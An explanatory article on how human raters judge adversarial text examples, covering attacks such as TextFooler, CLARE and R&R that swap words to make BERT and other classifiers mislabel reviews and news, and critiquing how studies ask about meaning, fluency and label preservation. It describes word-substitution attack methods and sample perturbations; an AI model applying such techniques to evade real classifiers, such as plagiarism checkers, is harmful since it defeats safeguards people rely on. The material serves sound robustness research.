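# Human evaluation of adversarial text: how raters judge similarity, fluency and label preservation

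## Why do adversarial text examples need human judges?

An adversarial text example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would give it the same label as before. A classifier is a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier for film reviews returns "positive" or "negative", and one for news might choose among world, sports, business and science. Most classifiers also return a confidence, such as 84% negative. We can write a classifier as a function $F$ from texts to labels. Each text $x$ also has a correct label $y$, which $F(x)$ may or may not match.

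Researchers use adversarial examples to find out how fragile classifiers are. They produce them with an attack, an automatic method that takes an unaltered text (the original) and keeps changing it, often by swapping words for near-synonyms, until the classifier gives it a different label. This fragility is a practical concern because a plagiarist, for instance, might reword a paper just enough to get it past a plagiarism checker.

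Papers usually lead with the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified originals for which the attack finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked 1,000 correctly classified film reviews and flipped the classifier's label on 97% of them. Other papers give the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, from which readers can calculate the success rate. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested their attack, TextFooler, on BERT, a pre-trained language model that they had tuned to classify reviews. BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on 86.6% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly (74.5 of every 86.0).

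Saying that a classifier gets an altered text wrong assumes that $y$, the correct label of the original, still applies. The computer can only check whether $F(x_{adv})$, the label that the classifier gives the altered text, differs from $y$. Nobody has labelled the altered text itself. In the Yelp reviews, one of the datasets that Jin and colleagues used, the correct label comes from the reviewer's star rating, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. An altered review has no star rating, so the software reuses the original label, and somebody has to read the new text to find out whether that label still fits.

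### From pictures to sentences

In image recognition, where the idea of adversarial examples began, it made sense to assume that an altered input kept its original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a fast method that shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. In the standard illustration, the classifier confidently labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after this shift. A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers, so the size of a change can be measured as the distance $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$ between the original and altered pictures. As *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial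 Perturbations* (2026) explains, this distance can be so small that the two pictures look identical to people. When it is, the altered picture still shows a panda, and no human judge is needed to confirm the label.

Words are discrete, so an attack cannot change a sentence by an amount too small to see. Alzantot and colleagues write that in text, "all changes are perceptible". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about as small as text allows. Adding one letter to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", so that "film" becomes "films", changes BERT's prediction from negative to positive. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the difference.

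Visible edits to a text matter because even small ones can change its meaning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warned that changing one word sometimes changes the meaning of a sentence drastically, and that an attack defeats its purpose if the correct output changes along with the classifier's. Counting edits doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. The extra "s" on "films" adds one letter and leaves the advice to the reader intact, while inserting "not" adds three and can reverse a verdict. Another survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), noted that distance between texts is harder to measure than distance between images, and called for more human evaluations.

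### Four conditions

Since an invisible change is not available, researchers have had to say what should take its place. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, list four criteria for a good adversarial example in text, and the list in Jin and colleagues' paper comes to the same thing:

1. It fools the classifier.
2. It is similar to its original, which in text mostly means that it has the same meaning.
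3. It is fluent, so that it reads as natural and grammatical.
4. It keeps its label: the correct label of the original is still the correct label of the altered text.

Morris and colleagues use a line of Shakespeare to illustrate failures of similarity and fluency. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" fails on similarity because it changes the meaning, though it is still good English. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but fails on fluency because its grammar is wrong.

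A computer can settle the first condition by running the classifier. The other three concern what a text is like for a reader, and Jin and colleagues word them accordingly: the prediction *by humans* should stay the same, and the meaning should match *as judged by humans*. Their formal definition is a good deal thinner. It calls an altered text valid when

$$F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x_{adv}, x) \geq \epsilon,$$

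where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is some automatic similarity score and $\epsilon$ a minimum that the researcher picks. The correct label of $x_{adv}$ appears nowhere in the formula. An attack can satisfy it to the letter and produce a text whose label has changed, which is why the same paper goes on to a separate human evaluation.

### Why similarity does not secure the label

The fourth condition, that the label is preserved, is needed because similarity to the original does not guarantee it. Xu and colleagues argue that text differs from images in this respect. A picture that looks like the panda picture is generally a picture of a panda, so visual similarity already implies that the label has survived. But a sentence can stay close to its original and acquire the opposite sentiment, because sentiment may depend on a single word. In their example, changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves most of the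 sentence's content the same but turns a recommendation into faint praise or worse.

Attacks become trivial if they don't have to preserve the text's correct label. An attacker can beat a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful", or beat a system that answers questions about the year of an event by replacing the year with another number. In both cases the output changes, as it should, but the attack success rate counts the correct new output as a model failure.

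A text can pass a similarity check even when its correct label has changed, because similarity is a matter of degree and in practice researchers set the cut-off somewhere below identical meaning. A twenty-word review with one word changed can score high overall, even if that word gave the verdict and changing it reverses the label in a two-way task. A strict enough similarity condition might have excluded the swap of "amazing" for "awful", since the two words are hardly similar in meaning. Morris and colleagues hold that the correct label normally stays the same as long as the meaning really does.

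An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" in Shakespeare's line alters the meaning but not the label, since the line is still Early Modern English. Raters therefore need separate questions about similarity and label preservation.

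### "Hardly memorable"

Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly selected attempts to attack BERT on one-sentence film reviews, alongside TextFooler's results. One original review calls its film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT correctly labels it negative with 83.9% confidence. TextFooler changes "hardly" to "just", and BERT switches to positive with 99.8% confidence, so the attack succeeds and stops.

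Whether BERT has made a mistake depends on how people read "just memorable". The attack presumably swapped "hardly" for "just" because their meanings sometimes overlap, as in "she had hardly sat down" and "she had just sat down", which describe nearly the same moment. But "hardly memorable" means forgettable, while "just memorable" is ambiguous. It might mean "simply memorable", a compliment that makes "positive" a defensible label. It might also mean "only just memorable", in which case the correct label is still negative and BERT is wrong with near-total confidence. A third reader might find the phrase too odd to support either label. The attack success rate is the same under all these readings, and running BERT again would not help to choose between them, so several people need to judge the sentence.

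Other cases are easier to judge. In another of the ten, the attack changes a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" to one "pompous enough" to do so, and BERT's prediction changes from 99.1% positive to 59.2% negative. Most readers would probably agree with the new prediction, since the attack has added an insult to the review. In a pair from Alzantot and colleagues, a film with "terrible acting, terrible plot" becomes one with "horrific acting, horrific plot". Both versions are clearly negative, yet the classifier's prediction changes from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive. This is a valid adversarial example because its correct label has not changed.

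Adversarial examples often lose their original label. The participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals they read but only 71.86% of the adversarial examples. People who write adversarial examples also have trouble preserving the label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), other readers found that only 58% of the human-written examples that fooled the classifier had kept their sentiment.

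### Paid raters and automatic stand-ins

The people who make these judgements are called raters. Some are volunteers or colleagues, but many come from crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where researchers post many small paid tasks for strangers to complete. On Mechanical Turk, the researcher can accept or reject a worker's submission. A worker's approval rate is the share of their past work that was accepted, and researchers use it to filter workers. Morris and colleagues admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%.

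In a typical task, the rater sees one text, or an original and its altered version side by side, and answers a question. To judge the label, the rater picks from the same list as the classifier, sometimes with "cannot tell" added. For similarity and fluency, researchers often use a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers they can turn into numbers and average. Morris and colleagues, for instance, asked raters to respond to the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

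Raters earned 6 cents per answer, and each pair received ten answers, so 100 pairs cost only $60. The cost is much higher if people have to check texts while the attack is still searching. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for each one-sentence film review. About twenty of those queries only test which words matter, and the rest test candidate texts. Ten paid ratings for each candidate would cost close to $90 per review, or nearly $90,000 for the 1,000 reviews in the experiment, and the attack would have to wait for the answers at every step.

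Researchers use automatic measures in place of human judges during the search for adversarial examples, and often in the final evaluation too. Sentence-encoder similarity is the cosine between the vectors that a language encoder computes from the original and altered texts, and values near 1 are taken to mean that the texts have the same meaning. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that clumsy or ungrammatical wording is harder to predict. Jin and colleagues call the cosine an "approximation" of similarity, and it can be a poor one. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that was effective against automated systems, but human judges found that only 7% of the texts in a sample of its output had kept their meaning.

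Neither number measures label preservation. Xu and colleagues offer automatic metrics for their other three criteria but none for this one, because they regard the judgement as "inherently a human decision". A second, stronger classifier could assign the labels, but its answer would also be a prediction about a text that nobody has labelled, and the same swapped word may fool it. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, scored their attack with sentence-encoder similarity and perplexity, and had the language model GPT-4o label the altered texts, but they also asked ten volunteers to label a sample.

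## What does a typical rating study look like from start to finish?

Most rating studies are part of a paper that introduces a new attack. The researchers measure the attack's success rate automatically, then ask a few people to check a sample of the output. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2022) includes a representative study. Its first author, Lei Xu, is not the Xu of *Elephant in the Room*. *R&R* appeared as a preprint in April 2021 and was published in November 2022.

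R&R, short for "rewrite and rollback", is also the name of the attack. It searches for altered texts that fool the classifier and also score well on automatic measures of fluency and similarity. Xu and colleagues report that its success rate beat that of the best earlier attack by 16.2%, 12.8% and 14.0% on three kinds of classifier. Those figures don't measure how the texts read. The automatic scores are weak evidence of fluency and similarity, because the attack was searching for texts that score well on such measures. The raters' judgements are a more independent check because the raters had no part in the search.

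### The sentences and the raters

The study compares R&R with two earlier attacks, TextFooler and CLARE. CLARE takes its new wording from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks in a sentence. The texts come from five datasets, including news, fake news and hate speech.

Xu and colleagues collected ratings for 100 adversarial sentences per attack, with two Mechanical Turk workers on each task, giving 200 answers per attack for each question. More than two people may have taken part, since different pairs of workers can rate different sentences.

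Samples like this contain only the attack's successes. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), for example, drew its 200 texts per dataset from those that had already fooled the classifier. If an attack fails on the hardest originals, nobody rates its attempts at them. When two attacks have different success rates, raters may therefore judge them on sentences of different difficulty, unless the researchers choose originals on which both succeeded.

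The R&R study required workers to be in the United States and to have an approval rate above 95%. The location requirement is a rough way to find people who read English well.

### Three tasks

Each task covers one of the conditions that a computer cannot check. The paper's appendix shows all three task screens, so another team could ask new raters the same questions.

1. **Similarity.** The rater sees the original and the adversarial sentence together and scores how similar they are from 1 to 5.
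2. **Fluency.** The rater sees one sentence alone and scores it from 1 to 5. The screen describes each of the five points in words, so that a 3 means roughly the same thing to different people.
3. **Label match.** The rater judges whether the sentence fits the label of its original. The result is 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and 0.5 for something in between.

Suppose two raters had received the film review from the previous section, in which TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". A rater who takes "just" to mean "only just" might give the pair a 4 for similarity, while one who reads the phrase as praise might give it a 2. Neither would have much reason to mark the sentence down for fluency. The first would probably say that the label "negative" still fits, and the second that it doesn't. Averaging their answers would give the sentence a similarity of 3 and a label match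 of 0.5, although neither rater gave those scores.

Raters judge fluency without seeing the original text because a real reader of an altered review would have nothing to compare it with, and a rater who can see both versions may just look for the changed word. But without the original, raters can't tell which faults the attack introduced, so a clumsy sentence by the original author counts against the attack.

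### Reading the scores

The results are average ratings for each attack on each dataset and question. R&R has the highest similarity and fluency on four of the five datasets. On AG's News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, its mean fluency is 3.87, compared with 3.58 and 3.65 for the other two attacks. Its lead of 0.22 over the runner-up is equivalent to raising 22 of every 100 ratings by one point.

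The fluency figures for fake news are also 3.58, 3.65 and 3.87. Xu and colleagues don't comment on this, but a copying error seems more likely than three averages matching to two decimal places on two different sets of texts. Until someone checks the underlying ratings, it is safer to count the two columns as one result, which leaves R&R ahead on fluency in three distinct sets of figures rather than four.

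Hate speech is the dataset on which R&R does not lead. It also has a striking gap in label match, where TextFooler's mean is 0.46 and CLARE's is 0.81. It would be wrong to read 0.46 as "46% of the sentences kept their label", because some of the scores may be halves. If $p$ is the share of scores equal to 1 and $q$ the share equal to 0.5, then

$$\text{mean label match} = p + \frac{q}{2}.$$

A mean of 0.46 could come from 46% ones and 54% zeros, or from 20% ones, 52% halves and 28% zeros. In the first case most of the sentences have lost their label, and in the second most are only doubtful. But the mean still limits the share of full matches. That share can be at most 46% for TextFooler, and it must be at least 62% for CLARE, whose mean of 0.81 is what 62% ones and 38% halves would give. So CLARE did better at keeping the label on this dataset, however many of the scores were halves.

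One plausible explanation is that an attack which replaces a slur with a milder near-synonym may fool the classifier by removing the hate.

CLARE doesn't always preserve labels better than TextFooler. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* tested both methods on film and service reviews and found the reverse. Participants gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's altered texts and only 55.4% of CLARE's, when guessing between the two labels would get about 50%. The two studies used different raters, questions and texts, so the reversal could have several causes. It's still a good reason not to assume that a label-match score from one dataset applies to another.

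Xu and colleagues did not collect label-match ratings for fake news, because raters who cannot tell whether a news story is fake also cannot judge whether an altered version has kept its label.

### What the paper leaves out

Neither the main text nor the appendix has ratings of the unaltered originals, which is probably the omission that matters most for interpreting the fluency scores. A score of 3.87 out of 5 may be better than it looks, because people don't give ordinary human writing a 5 either. Two other studies mixed originals in with the adversarial examples, and their results give some idea of how unaltered text usually scores. Jin and colleagues had two volunteers rate TextFooler's output on film reviews and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. *A Context-Aware Approach* had three volunteers rate news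 items and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs from more varied sources.

| Study and dataset | Similarity (0 to 1) | Fluency of originals (1 to 5) | Fluency of adversarial examples (1 to 5) | Label match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, film reviews | 0.91 | 4.22 | 4.01 | 92% |
| Jin and colleagues, SNLI | 0.86 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 85% |
| *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, AG's News | 0.86 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 77% |
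| *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, MultiNLI | 0.89 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 84% |

The difference between the two middle columns shows how much each attack reduced fluency. TextFooler lowered the film reviews' score by 0.21 of a point, from 4.22. The attack in *A Context-Aware Approach* lowered the news items' score by 0.5. R&R scored 3.87 on AG's News, but there is no score for the original texts to compare this with. If its raters would have given the originals 4.1, as the volunteers in the other study did, the attack did modest damage, and if they would have given them 3.9, it did almost none. We can't assume 4.1, because different people with different instructions use the scale differently. The comparison among the three attacks is more reliable, since all three went through the same tasks. R&R's lead of 0.22 is not small, since it is about as large as the whole drop that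 Jin and colleagues found between original and altered reviews.

Xu and colleagues also don't report inter-rater agreement. In the "just memorable" example, ratings of 2 and 4 average to 3, the same as if both raters had chosen the middle of the scale. Agreement figures would help show whether the scores reflect real differences in quality between sentences or depend largely on who happened to take the task. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, which would help show whether a lead like 0.22 exceeds chance. It doesn't report the workers' pay either, so readers can't judge how much time a worker could afford to spend on each sentence.

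The paper also doesn't identify which of its three classifiers the rated sentences had fooled. An attack may have to damage a text more to fool a stronger classifier. On AG's News, Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 15.2% of the words to fool a convolutional network, an older and simpler kind of classifier, but 22.0% to fool BERT. The average sentence-encoder similarity between the original and altered texts was 0.76 for the convolutional network and 0.57 for BERT. Raters who saw only the texts that fooled the convolutional network would probably think better of the attack.

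This can make it hard to relate a paper's human ratings to its attack results. Jin and colleagues do name their classifiers, and the film reviews that their volunteers rated had fooled an LSTM, another older type of network. TextFooler changed 14.9% of the words in reviews to fool the LSTM, against 16.7% for BERT. The 92% label match in the table therefore applies to the reviews that fooled the LSTM, and it isn't a check on TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the same dataset.

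### How ordinary is it?

These limitations don't make the R&R study unusually weak. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* lists the human evaluations in 15 earlier attack papers. Three papers had none, eight had between two and six participants, and two used people but did not report how many. Only the paper on the TextBugger attack reported more than 20 participants, with 297. Of the 12 papers with some human evaluation, ten had people rate a single attack, so they don't show whether a rival attack's output would have fared better with the same raters. The R&R study compares three attacks, includes the questions it used, and has raters judge the label separately from the meaning, which is more than many papers offer.

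*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) still uses this basic design. It tests embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, by rewriting the texts and measuring how far performance drops. For each of eight kinds of rewriting, three annotators scored 100 pairs of texts for similarity and fluency, again from 1 to 5, giving 4,800 ratings in total. HTEB set a pass mark in advance, requiring each kind of rewriting to average at least 3, defined as "acceptable", to be included. Xu and colleagues had no such threshold, so they could use their ratings only to rank the attacks. HTEB also treats similarity and fluency as only indirect evidence that a label has survived, and includes a small additional study that tests label preservation directly.

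## How should raters be asked whether the meaning is preserved?

The raters in the R&R study scored how similar two sentences were. Morris and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to ask about meaning. People may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, and an attack that swaps a few words nearly always produces such pairs.

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a restaurant reviewer complains that "the quality of the food has really plummeted over the past year", and CLARE changes "plummeted" to "soared". The two versions of the review share 28 of their 29 words, but the second praises the food. A rater asked how similar they are could justify a high score based on the wording or a low one based on the content. Asking whether the meaning is the same leaves much less room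 for interpretation.

The word "similar" is also the easiest for researchers to use, because Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form called "Semantic Similarity", with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues wrote their own form instead. They told raters to decide whether two texts "mean different things or the same", then asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with the statement that the changes "preserve the original meaning".

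Morris and colleagues propose that an adversarial example should pass only if raters give it an average score of at least 4, where 4 means they "agree" that the meaning is preserved.

The form shows the two texts side by side, in random order, so a rater can't assume the text on the right is the altered one. A script highlights the characters that differ. This makes it hard to overlook a single changed word in a long review, though it may lead raters to compare the highlighted words and skip the rest.

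Morris and colleagues argue for their wording but don't test it. They say people tend to rate sentences with many shared words as similar, but give no figures for how much this raises the scores. Researchers could test this simply by assigning each rater at random to one of the two questions, using the same pairs for both, and comparing the average scores. At the rate Morris and colleagues paid, ten answers to each question on 100 pairs would cost $120. Without such a test, the case for the new statement rests on its greater clarity, and we can only guess how much shared words inflate the scores.

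### The ratings under the new statement

Morris and colleagues used their statement to evaluate two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly sampled 100 successful adversarial examples and collected ten answers on each.

Raters gave TextFooler an average of 3.41 on long film reviews from IMDB, 3.37 on one-sentence film reviews and 3.05 on Yelp reviews, or 3.28 overall. The genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both attacks scored well below 4. Morris and colleagues describe TextFooler's raters as "not sure" on average, and they later used ratings of this kind to tighten TextFooler's automatic checks.

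The gap between the two attacks is harder to interpret because TextFooler attacked BERT, the genetic attack targeted an LSTM, and the datasets also differed. The main text mentions only IMDB for the genetic attack, while the appendix also lists Yelp. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it checks sentence-encoder similarity during its search, but they did not isolate that cause.

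An average over a whole attack also doesn't tell us how many of its examples passed. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples reached 4 or more. The other examples must have scored at least 1, the bottom of the scale, so the overall mean $m$ is at least $4p + (1-p)$. Rearranging gives

$$p \leq \frac{m-1}{3}.$$

With an average score of 3.28, at least 24% of TextFooler's examples must have fallen below the pass mark. For the genetic attack, which averaged 2.70, the minimum is 43%. The true shares could be much higher, because every example could have scored close to the mean and failed.

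The raters often disagreed. For each pair, an average of 5.09 of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

### Removing the middle of the scale

On a five-point scale, raters can choose 3 and avoid deciding whether the meaning is preserved. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, removed that option by having their five raters choose among 1 (strongly disagree), 2 (disagree), 3 (agree) and 4 (strongly agree). The instructions asked raters whether the two sentences "have similar meaning" and told them to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies.

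This wording is a compromise that keeps the word "similar" but applies it to the meaning, so shared vocabulary alone shouldn't lead to a high score. The instruction about grammar helps raters judge meaning separately from fluency. Without it, a rater might mark down "a grates, lanky flick" partly because the grammar is wrong.

Herel and colleagues averaged the five scores and counted a pair as similar if the mean was at least 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. They report that passing or failing pairs with a mean of exactly 2.5 made no noticeable difference. That mean is impossible with five raters, because five whole-number scores can't add up to 12.5.

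However, averaging the ratings before applying the cut-off can overrule the majority. If three raters choose 2 and two choose 4, the mean is 2.8 and the pair passes, although most raters disagreed that the meanings were similar. If three choose 3 and two choose 1, the mean is 2.2 and the pair fails, although most raters agreed that the meanings were similar.

The results differed sharply by dataset. For TextFooler in its usual form, the published figures imply that 43 of 100 pairs of one-sentence film reviews passed, compared with only 8 of 100 pairs of Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are much longer, so an attack that replaces about a tenth of the words makes many more swaps in each one, and a single bad swap may spoil the meaning.

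### Yes or no

Lei and colleagues asked raters a yes-or-no question: "Do these modifications preserve the meaning of the REFERENCE TEXT?" Raters saw the original and a modified text with the changes in bold. The study covered 100 Yelp reviews, with six answers for each adversarial example. The paper's own attack, PLAT, replaces whole phrases. Raters answered yes 39.8% of the time for PLAT and 33.3% for CLARE.

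These figures are shares of answers, not of examples. Lei and colleagues write that less than 40% of the examples keep their meaning, but the figure of 39.8% could also arise if raters were split on nearly every example. Reporting how many examples had a majority of their six answers in favor of preserved meaning would have distinguished the two cases.

A yes-or-no question is easy to understand, and raters don't have to work out what a 3 on a scale means. But it gives them no way to report a small change. In PLAT's version of the restaurant review, the food "has also somewhat plummeted", where the original has "really plummeted". The food has still got worse, but the wording is less emphatic. On a five-point scale, many raters would probably choose 3 or 4. With a yes-or-no question, they have to decide whether the weaker emphasis counts as a change in meaning.

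The instructions above the question favor "no" in a case like this. They tell raters to check whether the modified words "mean the same thing" as the words they replace, and "also somewhat" clearly doesn't mean "really". But the question itself is about the meaning of the whole text, which is a more lenient test. Some raters may have followed the instructions and others the question.

Morris and colleagues went further in a separate task, which showed raters two words without a sentence. Raters said how far they agreed that, in general, replacing the first word with the second preserves the meaning of a sentence. Each answer cost 2 cents, a third of the price of comparing two passages, and researchers can reuse it wherever the same swap occurs. But the right answer often depends on the sentence. "Porcelain" can replace "china" in a description of a tea set, but TextFooler made that swap in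 a review that mentions importing cables "from the us and china", where it changes the meaning.

### Two copies of the same text

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested whether raters give identical texts the top score on such a scale. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the similarity of adversarial examples to their originals from 1 to 5, with five workers rating each pair. They also had workers rate pairs in which both texts were the same original. The correct score for an identical pair is 5, so any shortfall comes from the raters or the task.

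| Dataset | Average length in words | Identical pairs | Adversarial pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 258 | 4.13 | 3.40 | 0.73 |
| AG's News | 43 | 4.96 | 3.29 | 1.67 |

Raters gave two copies of the same news item a 5 almost every time, as expected, but two copies of the same film review averaged almost a full point below 5. Meng and Wattenhofer attribute this to length. A rater has to compare more than 500 words to be sure that two average reviews are identical, and some raters presumably skimmed or hedged. Reluctance to use the top of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the news raters used it readily.

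Relative to the scores for identical pairs, the adversarial scores fell more than twice as far on news as on film reviews. This fits the share of words the attack replaced, which was about 15% in the news items and about 3% in the film reviews. Without the identical pairs as a control, the adversarial scores of 3.40 and 3.29 would suggest that the attack preserved meaning about equally well on both datasets.

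Subtraction is only a rough correction, because careless answers pull scores towards the middle from both directions. Suppose that a share $g$ of the answers was random, with an average of 3, and that the other raters would have given an average of $s$. The observed mean is then

$$m = (1-g)s + 3g.$$

Identical pairs should score $s = 5$, so the film reviews' mean of 4.13 implies that about 44% of the answers were random. If the same share applied to the adversarial reviews, the careful raters' average for them would be about 3.7. The news score would barely move from 3.3. Careless raters probably don't all answer at random, and those who skim may well lean towards 4 or 5. Still, the calculation shows that a long text can lower an adversarial example's score even where the attack did no damage.

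Highlighting would probably remove most of the problem, since an identical pair would have nothing highlighted. But it would also make the control less useful, because a rater could answer correctly without reading the texts. A second control, which Meng and Wattenhofer don't report, could pair an original with an unrelated text. This would show how close to 1 the ratings get when none of the meaning is preserved.

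### Asking about "closeness"

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, wanted a single judgement of how close readers find an adversarial example to its original, without separating meaning from grammar or style. They told Mechanical Turk workers which sentence a person had written and which a computer had altered, coloured the changed words, and asked how close the altered sentence was to the original, on a scale from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different).

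TextFooler produced the pairs, 603 from one-sentence film reviews and 1,800 from reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies. For the Trustpilot reviews, the attacked classifier predicted whether the reviewer was a man or a woman. Each pair had one rater, except for 63 film-review pairs and 300 Trustpilot pairs, which had three. For those, Tonni and colleagues used the median score.

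The averages were 2.94 for the film reviews and 2.82 for Trustpilot. They are close together, but the scores behind them are not:

| Score | Film reviews | Trustpilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very close) | 17.1% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 20.2% |
| 5 (very different) | 19.4% | 4.7% |

Raters called almost one in five altered film reviews "very different" from the original, four times the share for Trustpilot reviews. The film reviews also received more scores of 1, at the other end of the scale, which brought their average back towards the middle. Readers who want to know how often an attack badly changes a sentence's meaning therefore need the distribution of scores as well as the average.

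Tonni and colleagues take the averages near 3 as a sign that the raters had calibrated themselves to the scale. If so, that can also be a problem, because raters who see only TextFooler's output may come to use 1 for the best of it and 5 for the worst. Their average will then be near 3 however good or bad the attack is. Including some identical pairs and some unrelated ones would make this less likely.

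On the pairs with three raters, scores differed from the median by an average of 0.61 for film reviews and 0.62 for Trustpilot reviews. Complete agreement would give 0, and the largest possible value is 1.33. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 on the same pair would give 0.67, which is close to both averages. All three raters agreed on only 14% of the film reviews and 7% of the Trustpilot reviews. Tonni and colleagues had expected raters to be more consistent if they could see the original, but the average difference was also 0.61 for an earlier group, who rated how suspicious the film reviews looked without seeing any originals.

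The study also looked at which changes raters disliked. The 100 Trustpilot pairs with an altered name of a person, place or organisation averaged 3.12, against 2.82 overall. The pair with "porcelain" in place of the country got a 5. In a regression, changing a name added about 0.3 of a point ($p = 0.003$). The 598 pairs with a mismatched word form, such as "technician" for "technical", averaged 2.84, about the same as the rest. Only 22 pairs contained a stray foreign word, too few to support a conclusion. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so protecting names would fix only a small part of what raters objected to.

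Tonni and colleagues then reran the attack with rules against all three kinds of change, on the 449 Trustpilot reviews that had scored 4 or 5. New ratings were better for 247 of them, and the overall average fell from 2.82 to 2.54. This probably overstates the benefit. The new average uses the better score from the two versions of each review, so it could not have risen. The 449 reviews were also chosen for their bad scores, most of which came from a single rater. Given how much raters disagreed, a second rating of the same texts would have improved many of those scores too. Rating the old versions again alongside the new ones would have shown how many.

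### One attack on four scales

Raters have judged TextFooler's output on one-sentence film reviews under four of these schemes, including the 0-to-1 similarity score of Jin and colleagues from the previous section. The last column of the table shows each average rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Study | Raters judged | Answers | Result | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | similarity | 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
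| Morris and colleagues | whether the changes preserve the meaning | 1 to 5, high is good | 3.37 | 0.6 |
| Tonni and colleagues | closeness to the original | 1 to 5, low is good | 2.94 | 0.5 |
| Herel and colleagues | whether the meanings are similar | 1 to 4, mean of 2.5 passes | 43% passed | not possible |

TextFooler looks either excellent or mediocre at preserving meaning, depending on the row. Rescaling makes the numbers look comparable, but it assumes that the answers are evenly spaced and that the ends of the scales mean the same thing, which they don't. A rater could find "a good film" and "a tolerable film" fairly similar and still strongly disagree that the change preserves the meaning.

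The response format can change the verdict even when raters' opinions stay the same. If two of five raters mildly disagree that a pair has the same meaning and three mildly agree, they would answer 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 on the five-point scale of Morris and colleagues. The average is 3.2, so the pair fails to reach the pass mark of 4. On the four-point scale of Herel and colleagues, the same raters would answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the pair would pass with an average of 2.6. If the question were yes or no, 60% would answer yes.

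In the first two rows, the study that asked about similarity got 0.9 and the one that asked about preserved meaning got 0.6. Morris and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but the studies also used different raters, and their reviews had fooled different classifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. In another comparison, the scores were almost the same. On long IMDB reviews, Meng and Wattenhofer asked about similarity and got 3.40, and Morris and colleagues asked about meaning and got 3.41. Those scores came from two different attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of wording either.

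## How do raters judge fluency, grammar and signs of tampering?

An attack can preserve a text's meaning but make it read badly. Papers often check for this with one question about whether the text is fluent or "natural". That question combines three things: whether the text reads well, whether the attack added errors, and whether the text looks as if a computer altered it.

The same text can be judged differently on fluency, grammar and signs of tampering. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) includes a Yelp review complaining that a business needs "to hire experienced sales rep who are mature enough", in which the attack changes "experienced" to "skilled". The altered sentence reads badly because "sales rep who are" is ungrammatical, but the reviewer made that mistake and the attack added none.

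An attack can also add an error without making the text look tampered with. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras give the example of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One attack changes "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typo. Conversely, a text can be grammatical but look wrong. Morris and colleagues give the example "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line but mixes two periods of English.

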